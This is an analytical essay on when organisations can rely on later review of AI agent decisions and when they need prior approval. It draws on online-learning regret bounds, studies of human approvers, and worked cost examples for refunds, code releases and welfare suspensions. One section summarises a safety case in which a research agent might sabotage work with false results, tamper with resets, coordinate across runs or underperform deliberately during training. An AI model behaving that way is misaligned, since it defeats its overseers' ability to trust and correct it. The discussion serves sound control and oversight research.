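Christiano first supposes that the retailer can measure the cost of every decision exactly. We can start with a year in which an aligned agent handles all the refunds, then replace its decisions with the real agent's one at a time, in order, leaving the aligned agent to handle the rest. Each replacement worsens the retailer's result by the cost of that decision. Once we have replaced them all, the total change is the real agent's regret, which therefore equals the sum of the costs of its decisions.

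The retailer can retrain the agent to reduce these costs. Methods from online learning, the study of systems that learn as they work, keep the sum to roughly ρ√T when each result arrives before the next decision. The agent may do badly for a while when conditions change, such as when the retailer starts selling furniture. But if no single decision costs much, retraining can adapt the agent to the new cases before the losses become serious.

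The proof requires convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest point. Neural networks, which most modern AI systems use, have losses with many separate low points, and training may settle at a poor one.

Christiano accepts that nobody has proved the bound for neural networks. He argues that the agent only needs to do about as well as the best model training can find, and he expects it to because the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory. He may well be right, but the retailer's alternative could be a clerk instead of another model. If the clerk would beat every model training can find, the agent could have almost no regret by this standard and still be the worse choice.

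He also gives the argument only for k = 1 and says longer delays are basically the same, but they make a large difference to the numbers.

### A year of refunds

Suppose the retailer caps each refund at £200 and takes five days to find a fault and retrain the agent. Then ρ is £200, k is 10,000 refunds and T is 730,000 refunds for a year. Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound is:

ρk√T = £200 × 10,000 × 854 ≈ £1.7 billion

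This bound is nearly 12 times the total at stake, because the retailer would lose only £146 million if every refund in the year went wrong by the full £200. The bound falls below the total at stake only once T exceeds k². Here k² is 100 million refunds, which the agent would take 137 years to process.

A lower harm cap would reduce ρ, and therefore both the bound and the total at stake, but the bound would still take 137 years to fall below the total. Faster retraining would shorten that time. If the retailer corrected faults within five hours, k would be about 417 and the bound would fall below the total at stake after 87 days.

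Known results for learning with delayed feedback are much better. Joulani and colleagues build on a method that Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich published in 2002. Instead of one learner that waits five days for each result, the retailer would run about 10,000 learners that take turns. Each would handle one refund in every 10,000, so it would always know the result of its last decision before making the next. It would make 73 decisions a year, with a regret of about £200 × √73, or £1,709. All 10,000 learners together would have a regret of about £17.1 million. In general, the bound is:

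k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

A single learner can also achieve this rate, but only under some conditions. *Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) analyses gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each result. When results are delayed, the learner makes many adjustments before the effect of the first is known, so it can easily overshoot. If the adjustments are as large as they would be without a delay, the bound contains a term proportional to k√T, as in Christiano's goal. Smaller adjustments, chosen to suit the delay, reduce the bound to a multiple of √(kT). Unlike the method of taking turns, however, the proof of this better bound requires T to be at least k², so the retailer could not rely on it for 137 years either.

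In the worst case, no method can improve on √(kT) by more than a constant factor. An opponent could send the agent the same kind of case 10,000 times in a row, then switch to another kind just as the first results arrived. Real cases can also come in clusters. Langford and colleagues cite emails and search terms, which change with holidays and political events.

If cases instead arrive at random from a mix that never changes, an old result is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues show that the delay then adds a fixed amount to the regret rather than multiplying it. The table omits constants.

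| Situation | Bound on regret | For the retailer's first year | When it falls below the total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | ρ√T | £171,000 | Almost at once |
| Delay, cases from an unchanging mix | ρ√T + ρk | £2.2 million | Just over 5 days |
| Delay, any sequence of cases | ρ√(kT) | £17.1 million | 5 days |
| Christiano's goal | ρk√T | £1.7 billion | 137 years |

Even £17.1 million is more than half of the £29.2 million that the agent pays out in a year. By contrast, four five-day faults at £800 a day would cost £16,000 before repair. The bound is so much higher because it covers every possible sequence of cases, including one designed by an enemy. The retailer should therefore base its budget on estimates of harm rate and delay. The bound is more useful for showing how losses grow over time. After ten years the maximum would be £54 million, but the average per refund would have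 fallen from about £23 to £7.40.

The bound can't be used to decide how many refunds to audit either. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) considers learners that can track only a few decisions while they wait for the results. If the delay is fixed and each result reveals the loss from every alternative, tracking a small fixed number of decisions is enough to match the best possible bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In convex problems, the number tracked needs to grow only logarithmically with T (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, 2026).

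If the retailer tracked one refund at a time, it would see 73 results a year. For the fault that makes 1% of refunds wrong, a clerk who recognised 80% of the wrong ones would take 1.7 years on average to catch the first. The £17.1 million bound could still hold, since the fault costs only £292,000 a year. To keep its losses below £10,000, the retailer would have to audit far more refunds.

### When the measure of harm is wrong

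If the retailer measures harm incorrectly, retraining may not remove the error. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with an extra term:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases that the system would still get wrong after successful training, because the training signal is imperfect. The extra term has no square root, so the average loss per decision no longer falls towards zero. If ε′ is 1% and each error costs the full £200, errors cost £1.46 million every year, however often the retailer retrains the agent.

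Retraining could increase the harm. Mistaken refunds raise satisfaction scores, so if the retailer trains the agent on those scores, each round could make such refunds more common. Retraining more often would then make the problem grow faster.

Christiano recognises that nobody can measure the exact cost of every decision, partly because some effects become clear only years later. He would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

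He also warns that a low-stakes setting can still be very dangerous. Suppose safeguards force every large change to society to happen in small steps over thousands of days. No single decision could then do much damage, but if people did not understand what AI systems were doing, conditions could still get steadily worse.

The same could happen to the retailer's customers. The retailer retrains the agent every five days, or 73 times a year. If each new version refused another 0.1% of all honest claims, comparing it with the previous version would probably show nothing unusual. After three years, the agent would be refusing about 22% of honest claims. No refusal would cost a customer more than £200, so every decision would still meet the definition of low stakes.

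### Traps

Repeated correction also assumes that the system can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example where it cannot. An agent chooses repeatedly between actions a and b, and receives a reward of 1 each time as long as it keeps choosing a. If it ever chooses b, it enters a trap, a state where it receives no reward whatever it does afterwards.

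In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely, because trying the wrong action once is fatal. Whatever rule it follows, its regret will grow in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds. More data and faster retraining do not help, because the agent cannot recover from its first mistake.

The retailer could face a similar trap if its payment provider permanently closed the retailer's account after a single forbidden payment. The retailer might not know which payments would trigger the closure until the agent made one. The recovery tests described earlier can identify some traps, but only among actions the retailer thinks to test.

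Some standard definitions of regret hide this problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that online learning usually compares the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of inputs. Once the retailer has lost its account, the best policy can't pay refunds either, so the agent accumulates no further regret. Other researchers assume that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the system after each attempt. Kosoy adds that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

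Christiano's definition counts the lost future, because the loss from a decision includes everything that follows from it. But if one decision can destroy everything at stake, ρ is as large as the total at stake. For the retailer's year, even the bound that assumes no delay, ρ√T, is then 854 times that total.

The average loss can also be low when there is a serious risk of catastrophe. If each refund had a one-in-a-million chance of closing the account, the chance of losing the account within a year would be about 52%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra chance of catastrophe to approach zero, which is stricter than the usual requirement in online learning that the average regret per decision approach zero.

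### Asking before a dangerous action

An agent can learn to avoid traps with help from someone who already knows about them. In Kosoy's setup, the agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds and drops those that its observations make very unlikely. It acts alone only if its chosen action is safe in every world still on the list, and otherwise lets the advisor act.

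With this help, regret again grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its regret grows eightfold and the number of handovers only doubles. The proof assumes that the real world is on a finite list of possible worlds, each with finitely many states and actions, and few businesses could write such a list.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for advice when a case is too different from those it has already asked about. They assume that an action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, they prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. This is because the cases may fall into so many groups, each with its own safe action, that an agent that rarely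 asks has to guess in most of them.

The result is more encouraging if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for ordinary online learning to learn. The agent's extra risk and the share of cases it asks about then both approach zero as T grows. But they may do so very slowly. If n is the number of features needed to describe a case, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as:

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

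Ignoring constants and logarithms, for 730,000 refunds this is about 11% of cases if each refund needs one feature and 73% if each needs ten. With ten features, the retailer would still be asking about most refunds at the end of the year.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to performing well overall. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same position but may later reach a better one, so the comparison includes the loss from falling into a trap. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero, even if no situation repeats exactly.

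These results support prior approval for unfamiliar actions, because the agent gets help before it acts. They do not show that after-the-fact review can handle traps. They also depend on the agent seeing the features that matter. If a false claim looks like a true one, the agent would have no reason to ask about it. And if the mentor would approve a harmful action, the agent may learn to take it.

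### A safety case for an AI researcher

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes idea to a more serious problem than refunds. An AI agent that does research inside an AI company might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. They sketch a safety case for such an agent, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several of them, including Buhl, work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

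The company would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides who has won, and the training rewards the winner. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
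4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and might do one to two weeks of human work in that time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. Debates judge each of the agent's actions, and the company retrains the agent every k steps. Another version of the model checks the finished paper through repeated debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

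For the fourth claim, the company has to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions per run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is about five errors. If sabotage took 20 bad actions, a single run would probably be safe even if the agent made every error as damaging as possible. Four runs would provide enough errors if the agent could carry its plan from one to the next, so the argument depends on the reset between runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system would make the decisions in each.

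The reset also covers only the datacentre. If the company has already built its next model on a false result, it needs some other way to repair the damage.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. One major gap is that an agent might deliberately avoid some successful strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. They have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. They also expect good enough human judgements to be hard to get.

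They say the argument works only in low-stakes settings. Where a few errors can cause great harm, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third also fails, because the harm may come before retraining can correct the agent. An agent that behaved well only during training could do serious damage the first time it had the chance. They expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet the low-stakes condition.

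They still see a use for the argument, because early systems under careful restrictions might do valuable safety research in a low-stakes setting. For high-stakes settings, one of their suggestions is to apply similar checks to the actions an agent is considering before it takes them. This would mean approving actions in advance instead of reviewing them afterward.

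## Choosing between later review, prior approval and a mixture

If the retailer decides it cannot rely on correcting mistakes later, it can require prior approval instead. This costs more and keeps customers waiting, and it is safer only if the clerk notices the mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that people who approve an AI agent's actions miss many mistakes.

### What approvers miss

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

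Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published these results when it announced that the classifier would become the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But real users also approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions, though most of those requests are presumably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. Some may simply want a different plan, but people still seem to read plans more carefully than commands. This favours agents such as Devin that, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, ask for approval of the plan instead of each step.

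People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, but they also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

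A second group in Yan's experiment decided in advance whether the assistant could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first or must never take it. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. But asking a person about doubtful cases gives little protection if the person nearly always agrees.

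Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest work. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

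Experience only partly protects reviewers against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another experiment, with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a clerk has to fill in a form to reject a refund but can approve one with a click, the retailer should expect few rejections.

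Some people stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports cannot show how much damage approval prevented, because they cover only cases where damage occurred. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people focus on the actions they could not reverse.

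The refund agent would be particularly hard to supervise in this way because it is usually right. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can find a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one because they become complacent. A clerk who approved 480 refunds in an eight-hour shift would normally see a wrong one about every two days. The retailer should therefore plant errors among the refunds awaiting approval, as it does among those awaiting audit, before assuming that approvers catch 80% of errors.

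### Shavell's four factors

Governments face a similar choice between making people pay for any harm they cause and regulating dangerous activities beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect which approach is better. The table matches them to the quantities the retailer has been estimating.

| Shavell's factor | When it favours regulation | What the retailer should ask |
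|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows more than the people acting | Could an approver recognise a harmful refund before the agent pays it? |
| Ability to pay | The people acting could not pay for all the harm | How much could the retailer recover, and could it survive the worst episode? |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims often cannot find or sue whoever harmed them | How likely is an audit or a complaint to reveal the fault? |
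| Administrative costs | Regulation costs less to run than lawsuits | Does approving every refund cost less than auditing some and repairing the damage? |

For ordinary refunds, most of the answers favour later review. An approver knows little more about a broken kettle than the agent does, whereas warehouse staff will know in a week whether it came back. Audits find common faults within days and cost far less than having someone approve every refund. The exception is ability to pay, because a retailer with £50,000 in the bank could not survive a runaway fault unless payouts were limited.

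Shavell concluded that societies are broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

The comparison is weaker on incentives. Liability works partly because people take more care when they expect to pay for harm. An AI agent doesn't pay, so the incentive has to work on the company that runs it. The retailer has a strong reason to look for the fault when the agent overpays customers, because it bears the loss. But if the agent refuses honest claims, the loss falls on customers, and few will sue over £40, so the retailer could neglect the problem for years.

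Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) argues that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators do not know enough to set exactly the right rules, while liability fails when people escape lawsuits or cannot pay. An organisation that supervises an agent has similar reasons to combine prior approval with later review. Approval and caps can prevent harms the organisation could not pay for or repair, and later review can find mistakes that nobody could recognise beforehand.

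### The case for checking earlier

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person while the agent is still working. It says the need for such monitoring depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", such as a lasting memory or the freedom to choose its own tools. Because no single control catches everything, it recommends checks before each action, during it and across several steps.

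The report lists financial transactions as irreversible, alongside deleting data and sending messages. By that standard, the refund agent would need strong real-time controls. This seems too strict for a £40 refund that the retailer can often recall and easily afford to lose. Reversibility matters much less when a cap limits the harm, but the report does not include such limits as a separate factor among its three.

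Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that badly adjusted monitors can overwhelm people with warnings. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, suggest concentrating monitoring on risky uses. They cite a set of Anthropic's safety classifiers that originally added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a check that needs little computing on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first flagged. They also argue that organisations that restrict agents still need to monitor them, because restrictions only work against failures that somebody predicted.

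Some checks add almost no delay. *Look Before You Leap*, the September 2026 paper that proposes refusing actions that software cannot verify in advance, tested its method on 9,930 commands. The software checked whether each command had valid syntax, named an existing program and used options that the program accepted. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in less than three milliseconds. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid ones. All the false alarms came from the check on options, because the software could not always extract a full list from the program's help pages.

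The paper also reports tests of file edits. When an agent identified the place to edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit damaged 99.1% of files without producing an error message. A stricter method, which searched for the surrounding text and left the file unchanged when the match was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it completed only about half of the simpler edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method.

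These results support checking an action's form in advance, but they don't cover its purpose. A valid command can still delete the wrong customer's records. The researcher also created the errors artificially, and the only real model output in the tests was 51 commands and edits, all valid. The paper therefore cannot show how often the checks would prevent a mistake in everyday use.

The retailer could use the same idea for refunds. Its payment service can check that the order exists, that the customer paid at least that amount and that nobody has already refunded it. These checks should almost never block a good refund if the records are accurate. A check with a 10% false-alarm rate would be much less useful, because it would hold about 200 good refunds a day to stop at most two ordinary mistakes. If a clerk had to approve each held refund at a cost of 50p, the false alarms alone would cost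 £36,500 a year.

### A mixed rule for refunds

The minute a clerk spends approving a refund costs 25p. Suppose that night shifts, supervision and answering customers who ask where their money is add another 25p, so approval costs 50p per refund. Approving all 730,000 refunds a year would cost £365,000. If the approvers missed a fifth of the ordinary mistakes, which happen twice a day, the retailer would also lose £5,840 a year.

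For later review, the retailer cautiously budgets for six faults a year instead of four. With 40 audits a day, each fault costs £2,500 on average up to the first catch, plus £800 if the wait for the audit and the response together take a day. If the retailer recovers 60% of this £3,300, at a cost of 10p per pound recovered, it loses £1,518 per fault.

| Cost of later review | Per year |
|---|---|
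| Six faults at £1,518 each | £9,108 |
| 40 audits a day at 50p each | £7,300 |
| Two ordinary mistakes a day, with nothing recovered | £29,200 |
| Total | £45,608 |

Prior approval would cost about eight times as much as later review. Later review would still cost less even if its estimated cost were several times too low, which is reassuring because the number of faults is little more than a guess.

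For a large refund the comparison is different. If 0.1% of refunds are wrong and an approver catches 80% of those, approving a £40 refund prevents an average loss of 3.2p. The loss prevented reaches the 50p cost of approval only when the refund is £625:

£0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = £625

Also counting the losses from faults would lower this threshold to about £475. If approvers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, approval would be worth its cost only for refunds above about £3,700. All these figures assume that large refunds go wrong as often as small ones, and would halve if large refunds went wrong twice as often.

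The retailer does not need to settle on an exact figure. Its payment service already rejects refunds above £200, and it could send those to a clerk instead. If 1% of refunds exceed £200, approving these 20 a day would cost £3,650 a year. Raising the limit to £625 would save less than £2,500 of that, after allowing for the extra mistakes. A clerk with 20 refunds to approve is also more likely to read them than one with 480. The retailer could then adopt this rule:

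- The payment service rejects any refund that does not match an order or exceeds what the customer paid.
- The agent pays refunds of up to £200 immediately, within its hourly and daily limits, and a clerk audits 40 a day at random.
- A clerk approves larger refunds before payment.
- The agent has no permission to send customers' details to anyone else.

With six faults a year, the expected loss from faults is £9,108, just under the retailer's yearly limit of £10,000. The worst episode is harder to afford. Payouts are capped at £10,000 an hour, so a retailer with £50,000 in the bank has at most five hours to stop a fault that makes every refund wrong. If it spread its 40 audits evenly over the day and night and completed each one promptly, it would do five every three hours. At 80% sensitivity, the chance that all five miss such a fault is about one in 3,000. Staff would then have two hours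 to switch off the agent, which is possible, but a retailer that took four hours to respond last time would be wise to hold more cash or buy insurance.

### Eight combinations

The same reasoning applies to other systems. In the next table, a harm is reversible if somebody could fully repair or compensate for it before the undo deadline. It is bounded if an enforced cap limits the total harm in any period, and audited if reviewers sample the actions and could recognise the harm.

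| Reversible | Bounded | Audited | Is later review enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It can be, if the losses pass the yearly, worst-episode and deadline tests |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only if something else, such as a stock count, reveals the fault before the undo deadline |
| Yes | No | Yes | Only if an alarm catches any very large harm at once and staff have the capacity to repair all of it in time |
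| Yes | No | No | Only if nobody could overlook the harm, as when a whole website goes down, and staff can repair all of it in time |
| No | Yes | Yes | Only if the organisation can afford everything that could accumulate during its longest correction delay |
| No | Yes | No | Only if it can afford the maximum loss for as long as the system runs |
| No | No | Yes | No, whatever the audit rate |
| No | No | No | No |

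When a harm is bounded but irreversible, audits can greatly reduce the total loss. Suppose the retailer's agent can issue up to £200 a day in vouchers that customers can spend immediately. If audits catch a fault within ten days, it can cost up to £2,000, compared with up to £73,000 if it could run all year without audits.

No audit rate is high enough for actions that could cause irreversible and unbounded harm, because the first harmful action takes effect before anyone reviews it. The organisation has to check such actions in advance, enforce a limit on them or remove the agent's ability to perform them.

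A harm can be reversible in principle but too widespread to repair in time, as the slow recovery from CrowdStrike's update showed. An organisation should therefore call a harm reversible only if it could repair, in time, the largest number of cases that one fault might produce.

### A coding agent that releases its own changes

Suppose a company runs a restaurant booking website that earns £1,000 an hour. Its coding agent releases 20 changes a day, or 7,300 a year, and 1% of them stop bookings from working. The company gives each change to 1% of visitors for an hour, then to 10% for three hours, then to everyone. Software compares each group's bookings with those of other visitors and restores the old version if the group's bookings fall.

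| When the company catches the fault | Share of faults | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| After the first hour | 90% | £10 |
| At the end of the 10% stage | 8% | £310 |
| Two hours after full release | 2% | £2,310 |

The average fault costs £80, so 73 faults a year cost about £5,800. If an engineer on £60 an hour spent half an hour approving each change, approval would cost £219,000 a year. Even a perfect reviewer could save only the £5,800, so later review clearly passes the yearly test for this kind of fault. It probably passes the worst-episode test too, because an all-night outage would cost about £12,000. The undo deadline is easy to meet as long as the old version can still read bookings saved by the new one.

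Two kinds of change do not fit this calculation. All visitors share one database, so a change that deletes or rewrites bookings can damage everybody's data even during the 1% stage. A change to the login system might expose customers' details without affecting bookings, so the automated comparison would not detect the problem, and restoring the old version would not retrieve data a thief had already copied. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Two hours would be a fast correction for a booking fault, but a thief could easily copy a database in that time.

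An engineer should therefore approve changes to the database and the login system before release. If these make up 5% of all changes, or one a day, approval costs about £11,000 a year. Anthropic likewise still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The company should use the files a change touches, not the agent's own description, to decide whether the change needs approval.

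Some security holes will come from ordinary-looking changes that nobody approves. An engineer could review a random sample of these changes each week, but that is not enough, because a leak of customers' details cannot be undone and could be any size. The company also needs to keep the details in a separate system that the agent cannot alter and that releases one booking at a time, so that a hole in the website would expose far fewer people. Without such a system, the company should require approval for every change that could reach the data, even though this would slow the agent.

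### A system that suspends welfare payments

Suppose a welfare agency pays each claimant £100 a week. Its software looks for people who have not declared their income and suspends the payments of 100 people a week. Ten of those suspensions are wrong. Appeals take eight weeks on average, after which the agency repays everything it withheld.

Mistaken suspensions can do claimants lasting harm even though the agency later returns all the money, about £800 each time. The agency's accounts show a yearly loss close to zero, which makes later review look like an easy choice, but they leave out the time claimants spent without the money. If people can manage for an average of four weeks before they suffer lasting harm, such as losing their home, the race formula gives the share of appeals that succeed too late as 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or two-thirds. That is about 350 of the 520 people wrongly suspended each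 year.

The case fails the deadline test, and capping the amount withheld would not change that, because the harm of losing a home has little to do with the £800. Shavell's factors also favour prevention, because the agency does not pay for the hardship and few claimants can afford to sue. The people who suffer most may also be the least able to appeal, so complaints will understate the problem.

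A person should therefore approve each suspension before it takes effect. The approver has to make a fresh decision, because someone who applies the same faulty rule as the software, as reviewers of Robodebt's averaged incomes would have done, will approve all its mistakes. The approver should contact the claimant, look at payslips and form a view before seeing the software's recommendation. Passi and Singh recommend giving oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to act on what they find, because people without these risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

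If each approval takes half an hour at £20 an hour, approving all 5,200 suspensions a year costs £52,000. The earlier experiments give no reason to expect approvers to catch every mistake. If they catch 60%, 208 people a year will still lose their payments wrongly, so the agency also needs to correct mistakes faster.

| What the agency does | People suffering lasting harm each year |
|---|---|
| Suspends first and hears appeals in eight weeks | About 350 |
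| Adds approval that catches 60% of mistakes | About 140 |
| Also resolves disputes in one week on average | About 40 |
| Also gives two weeks' notice and keeps paying meanwhile | About 6 |

The notice period costs the most money, about £940,000 a year, because each week the agency would pay 90 people for two weeks too long. But it could recover some of this from later payments, and it knows in advance the most it could lose on each person. Later review can therefore handle overpayment, but it can't handle stopping somebody's payments too soon.

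These figures hold only if claimants can dispute a suspension during the notice period. Michigan's agency treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud, and some of its letters never arrived. A claimant who has not replied should keep receiving payments until someone has made a serious attempt to reach them. The agency should also cap suspensions at, say, 150 a week, so that a faulty update cannot cut off thousands of people at once.

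Requiring approval is much safer than suspending first, but the remaining harm is still irreversible, and six people a year may be too many. The agency could reduce the number further by never suspending people it knows to be at particular risk, such as those with serious illnesses, and pursuing any overpayments more slowly.

### When to reopen the decision

The best rule for supervising an agent can become unsuitable even if the agent's accuracy stays the same. If the retailer's agent speeds up and the clerk still audits 40 refunds a day, each fault will do more damage before the clerk first catches it. If the payment provider shortens its recall period from three days to one, the share of losses the retailer can recover will fall sharply. The retailer should recalculate after either change, and whenever someone raises a cap or gives the agent a new permission.

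Errors may also become more common. If approvers catch 80% of mistakes, requiring prior approval for an average £40 refund would pay for itself once about 1.6% of refunds were wrong on an ordinary day. That is sixteen times the present rate, so a small rise would not justify requiring approval for every refund. A rise concentrated in one product or customer group might still justify it for those refunds.

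The retailer should reconsider its choice of review if a customer, journalist or court discovers a fault that its own audits should have found. Such a discovery suggests that reviewers cannot recognise that kind of harm, so a larger sample may not help. The retailer should also reconsider if a fault lasts longer than the longest delay it budgeted for, or if only a cap prevented a serious loss. For the welfare agency, a rising share of successful appeals would be an early warning that approvers are letting mistakes through.

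Approval needs monitoring as well. If approvers start deciding each case within seconds, or catch fewer planted errors, the check may no longer be working. The organisation could then give each person fewer cases or rotate the work, as Yu and colleagues recommend for code review. A growing queue is another bad sign, because people under pressure tend to approve.

The evidence can also justify less approval. Suppose clerks review 7,300 large refunds in a year before approving them, and find no real errors but catch 80% of planted ones. By the rule of three, the error rate for those refunds is probably below about 0.05%. At that rate, approval saves more than it costs only for refunds above about £1,200, so the retailer could let the agent pay more of the large refunds without approval.
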